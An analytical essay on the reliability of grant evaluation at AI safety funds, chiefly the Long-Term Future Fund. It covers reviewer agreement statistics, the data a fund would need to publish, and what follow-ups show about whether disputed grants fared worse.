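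A fund's own scores could give a different figure for several reasons. The most serious is that managers may see the principal investigator's assessment before scoring, as they do at the ARM Fund. If the principal investigator's score has a reliability of 0.2 and three colleagues give scores close to it, the four scores might have an intraclass correlation of 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula would then give a reliability of 0.94 for their average, but the decision would rest mostly on one person's unreliable judgement. Hesselberg and colleagues make a similar point about panel discussions, which can bring scores together through authority or groupthink without making them more accurate.

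Shared backgrounds have a similar effect that is harder to detect. If the intraclass correlation among managers from one community were high, their ratings would predict those of another manager from that community, but not those of a capable outsider.

Managers also choose which applications to score. A manager who adds a score mainly when they think the principal investigator is wrong makes the fund look more divided than it is. One who mostly scores applications in a favourite field could make the fund look more united.

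LTFF managers took less care over scores far from the threshold. Differences between those scores lower *r* without affecting any grants. A fund should therefore also report how often two managers' scores fall on the same side of the threshold, with separate figures for strong and weak applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* did this for pairs of reviewers, using a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

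### What a fund would have to publish

A fund could calculate its own reliability from a fairly simple spreadsheet with one row for each score. It would need:

- a code for the application, including rejected ones;
- a code for the manager, and whether that manager was the principal investigator;
- the score that the manager gave before seeing anybody else's, and any later change;
- a separate score for catastrophic-risk relevance;
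- whether the manager chose to score the application or the fund assigned it, and who stayed out because of a conflict of interest;
- the threshold at the time and the final decision.

The LTFF probably still has overall scores for the 878 applications it received in the year to March 2023, which should be enough for a useful estimate of agreement. Erosheva and colleagues got a 95% confidence interval for *r* of 0.22 to 0.52 with 72 applications and three reviewers each, and of 0.31 to 0.37 with 2,076 applications. But the LTFF's single scores can't be used to separate relevance from other considerations, and many of the later scores may not be independent of the first.

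Privacy is a reasonable objection to publishing all this. Hesselberg and colleagues replaced the identities of reviewers and applications with codes and released their data and analysis scripts, but they had thousands of reviewers. At a fund with five managers, people could probably guess who gave the −4 even with codes. The fund could instead do the calculation privately and publish only *B*, *W*, the number of applications and the average number of scores for each. This would reveal nothing about any applicant or manager.

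An experiment would give a better answer than old scores. *Menage a Quoi?* reports that the Canadian Institutes of Health Research randomly selected 100 of the 406 applications in a fellowship competition and had three separate groups of three reviewers score each one. An AI safety fund could do this on a smaller scale by having two pairs of managers each score the same 50 applications, both for relevance and overall, and not discuss them until everyone has entered their scores. If each manager spent an hour on each application, the second pair would add 100 hours of work.

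## Whether doubted grants turned out worse

Evaluators can all agree and still be wrong, and a grant they disagree about can be the best one in the round. Suppose a fund has $80,000 left and two applicants each need all of it. A training course has an 80% chance of producing 10 units of benefit, so its expected value is 8. A theoretical research project has a 10% chance of producing 200 units and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 20.

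All four managers give the course a 3. Two give the theory a 5 because they can see how it might work, and the other two give it a 0 because they expect it to fail. The threshold is 2.9, so the course passes with an average of 3.0 and the theory falls short with 2.5, although the theory is worth two and a half times as much.

If the fund made the grant anyway, the sceptics would probably look right, because the project has only a 10% chance of success. Ten grants like it would all fail 35% of the time. If the true chance of success were 1%, the theory would be worth only 2, and ten such grants would all fail 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking 10% and 1% equally likely, and then saw ten grants fail, should put about 72% on the lower figure. Ten failures would therefore be some evidence against the champions, but would hardly prove them wrong.

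Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* proposes that agencies try funding some projects that reviewers rate both high and low, because a new idea may have a few champions and some critics. It also describes "golden tickets", which let one reviewer guarantee a project's funding whatever the others think. At least two private foundations in Europe are trying them.

Evidence from other fields gives only modest support to the idea that doubted grants turn out worse. Goldstein and Kearney, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose program directors choose projects at their own discretion. The directors tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about more, with no significant drop in short-term performance. So disagreement doesn't seem to be much of a warning sign when a knowledgeable person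 has chosen the project despite it.

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no association between how much reviewers disagreed about a funded application and how often other researchers cited the resulting papers. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, a study of 227 funded applications, those with better average scores did earn more citations, though citation counts varied a lot among applications with similar scores.

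That analysis left out one project with an exceptionally high citation count, to avoid a misleading trend. The exclusion was statistically reasonable, but a funder looking for rare successes would care about that project more than any other. Its reviewers had scored it well within the better half.

### The follow-ups that exist

No published follow-up of AI safety grants compares disputed grants with undisputed ones. The closest is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. At least two years after each grant, Sempere searched briefly for the grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged how the project had gone.

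| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with little information all did too, the figure would be 74%. Some may have, because Sempere followed up on a few grantees and found that some had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which seemed disappointing but might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

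The categories compare each grant with expectations, which would make it hard to compare doubted grants with the rest. A project can exceed low expectations and still achieve less than one that disappoints its supporters.

Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private, partly because a mistaken bad review could hurt a grantee, but published two. Robert Miles's videos did better than expected, with average views rising from about 20,000 to 107,000. Kocherga, the Moscow community space, did as well as expected, though mostly by its organiser's account. Other funders had been sceptical of work like Miles's, and the EA Meta Fund had turned Kocherga down, so both were doubted projects that went reasonably well. But two examples chosen for publication are weak evidence about the other 21.

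The seven grants on which LTFF managers are known to have disagreed all came from later rounds. But the managers recorded their April 2019 votes in a spreadsheet, and Sempere shared the private ratings with some of them, so they could have checked whether the grants with split votes did worse. They don't seem to have published such a comparison.

Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This gives some support to managers who rely on an applicant's track record when they can't judge the research.

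Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and recommended it to donors. It thought the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and it knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks. It also found that the fund needed to record more and better reasoning about its grants. The evaluation mainly assessed how the fund made decisions, so it can't show which decisions were right. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists the LTFF among the next funds to re-evaluate, but the fund's managers decided in 2026 to close it.

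Open Philanthropy has checked its predictions about grants on a much larger scale. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that its staff had made 2,850 forecasts, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year, and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The Brier score for those 743, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster would get 0, and somebody who always said 50% would get 0.25.

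Staff were therefore only somewhat better than chance at telling which events would happen, although their probabilities were mostly about right on average. The exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. Prieto notes that staff usually scored their own forecasts, and that another 487 were overdue for scoring. GiveWell did a similar study of the 198 results it had from 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023. It called its score reasonable but saw a lot of work left to do.

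Open Philanthropy's figures cover all its causes, including farm animal welfare, and mostly concern events like hiring and renewals. The forecasts also come from the person who investigated the grant. To learn from a dispute, a funder would need forecasts from the sceptic too. If the champion gives a project a 60% chance of producing a usable tool and the sceptic gives it 10%, the result is evidence about whose judgement to trust next time, though not about whether the tool matters.

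### What happened to the doubted research

Alex Turner's career went well after the 2019 grant, while the research that Oliver Habryka doubted has so far had little effect on advanced AI.

Turner's impact measure, called attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI system for changing its ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. A system that smashes a vase, for example, can no longer do anything that needs the vase. Turner showed that the method worked in tiny simulated worlds, and a 2020 paper that NeurIPS selected as a spotlight showed that it also worked in larger, more chaotic ones. Other researchers took the idea seriously. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarises a post on DeepMind's safety blog, compares the design choices in Turner's measure with those in a rival measure.

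Turner once gave a 65% chance, in a list of credences on his personal website, TurnTrout, that some version of the method would solve side-effect problems for a very wide range of real-world tasks, at least for AI less capable than people. By October 2024 he wrote there that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected such AI to come from robotics and trial-and-error learning in simulated games, but it came from language models, which are unlikely to take an instruction to clean the room so literally that they break vases. He thought the method might still be useful for AI agents one day, or that people might just ask an agent to check with them first.

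Habryka seems to have been right that impact measures wouldn't lead to much progress on the core problems, at least so far. But he objected partly to the philosophical assumptions, while Turner attributes the lack of progress mostly to AI developing differently than he had expected. Habryka's reasons may therefore not help in judging other projects.

Habryka also seems to have been right about Turner. Turner later popularised steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Dozens of papers followed up on this kind of work, though Turner and a colleague failed to improve Gemini's benchmark scores with steering vectors. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It is hard to say how much the LTFF's $30,000 contributed, since he was already a doctoral student working on alignment when he applied.

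Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes writing a 25-page proposal for contract limits and organising a petition that about 250 colleagues signed. A funder that counts safety researchers at leading AI companies would record his departure as a loss, while another might think resisting the deal was among the most useful things he did.

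Much less is public about Alex Zhu's three grantees. The assessments Zhu promised from MIRI researchers don't seem to have been published, though Zhu never said they would be. In the next round, EA Funds reported that MIRI researchers would evaluate a paper by another of Zhu's grantees, Alexander Siegenfeld, to help him decide what to work on next. The earlier assessments may also have been private advice. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether these three grants, whose writeups contained no reservations, did better or worse than Turner's.

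Agent foundations, the theory that Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016, still gets mixed ratings. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 survey, specialists on average rated the areas closest to it much less important than monitoring AI agents, but slightly more important than feature and circuit analysis. Nobody seems to have asked the same question in a 2026 survey. MIRI shifted towards policy and public communication in 2024, so its funding since then is poor evidence of what funders think of the theory.

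The 2016 advisers most doubted the work's value if deep learning soon produced transformative AI. That scenario looks much more likely now than it did then, so their doubts matter more, but they haven't been confirmed. Nate Soares's opposing view, that safety depends on a principled understanding of how AI reasons, hasn't been decisively tested either.

### How much the outcomes can show

The LTFF's detailed payout reports identify seven disputed grants, too few for a statistical comparison. Even if 70% of undisputed grants succeeded and only 50% of disputed ones did, a study would need about 93 grants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that large a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

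Even a large study of approved grants could mislead, because a disputed project usually needs a champion to get funded. If the disputed projects that were funded do as well as other grants, this may show that champions choose well, but not that disputed projects in general would do as well.

Funders would learn more by following rejected applicants. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* followed them in two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization. The approved scientists later published more papers than the rejected ones, but those papers were not consistently cited more, so the study found no clear evidence that the committee had picked the best applicants.

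Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented, so people can keep disagreeing about a project's relevance after they know how it turned out. *Review of Past Grants*, a forum post, criticises a $100,000 grant that LTFF made in 2022 for a video game about why it might be hard to switch off an AI. The developer seemed to have produced very little, and the grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. But the evaluator thought this was the normal result of funding such an early project, and still considered games a promising way to explain AI safety.

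Another commenter disagreed, pointing to a game about an AI that makes paperclips. More than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days, but the commenter knew of nobody it had persuaded to work on AI safety. The evaluator knew several people who had learned about safety ideas from it and guessed that the game was worth over $100,000. Their dispute was about a finished, popular game, so better information about the failed grant would probably not have settled it.

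Outcomes are still useful evidence. Research usually has to influence somebody before it can reduce a risk, and people can see whether other researchers build on it or companies use it. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being valuable, and that other researchers adopt 60% of valuable projects and 20% of worthless ones. Adoption should raise the probability that the project is valuable from 10% to 25%, and a lack of adoption should lower it to about 5%. A funder with hundreds of grants could learn a lot from updates of this size.

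Adoption is also a risky measure because researchers can share a mistake. Turner's theory of why AI systems might seek power led to another NeurIPS spotlight paper in 2021. He was proud of the mathematics, and a funder counting citations or prizes would have recorded a clear success. But by 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper because he thought it might mislead people about how trained AI systems behave.

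Intermediate results are probably better for identifying failures, since a project that produced nothing and taught nobody anything is unlikely to have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The LTFF should be able to find many of these projects, because someone at the fund said in a comment on *Review of Past Grants* that its grantees submitted progress reports every six months. Another commenter suggested that an outside evaluator could review about three years of grants for $60,000. With the managers' original scores, the evaluator could also check whether the managers had disagreed more about the failures than about the other grants.
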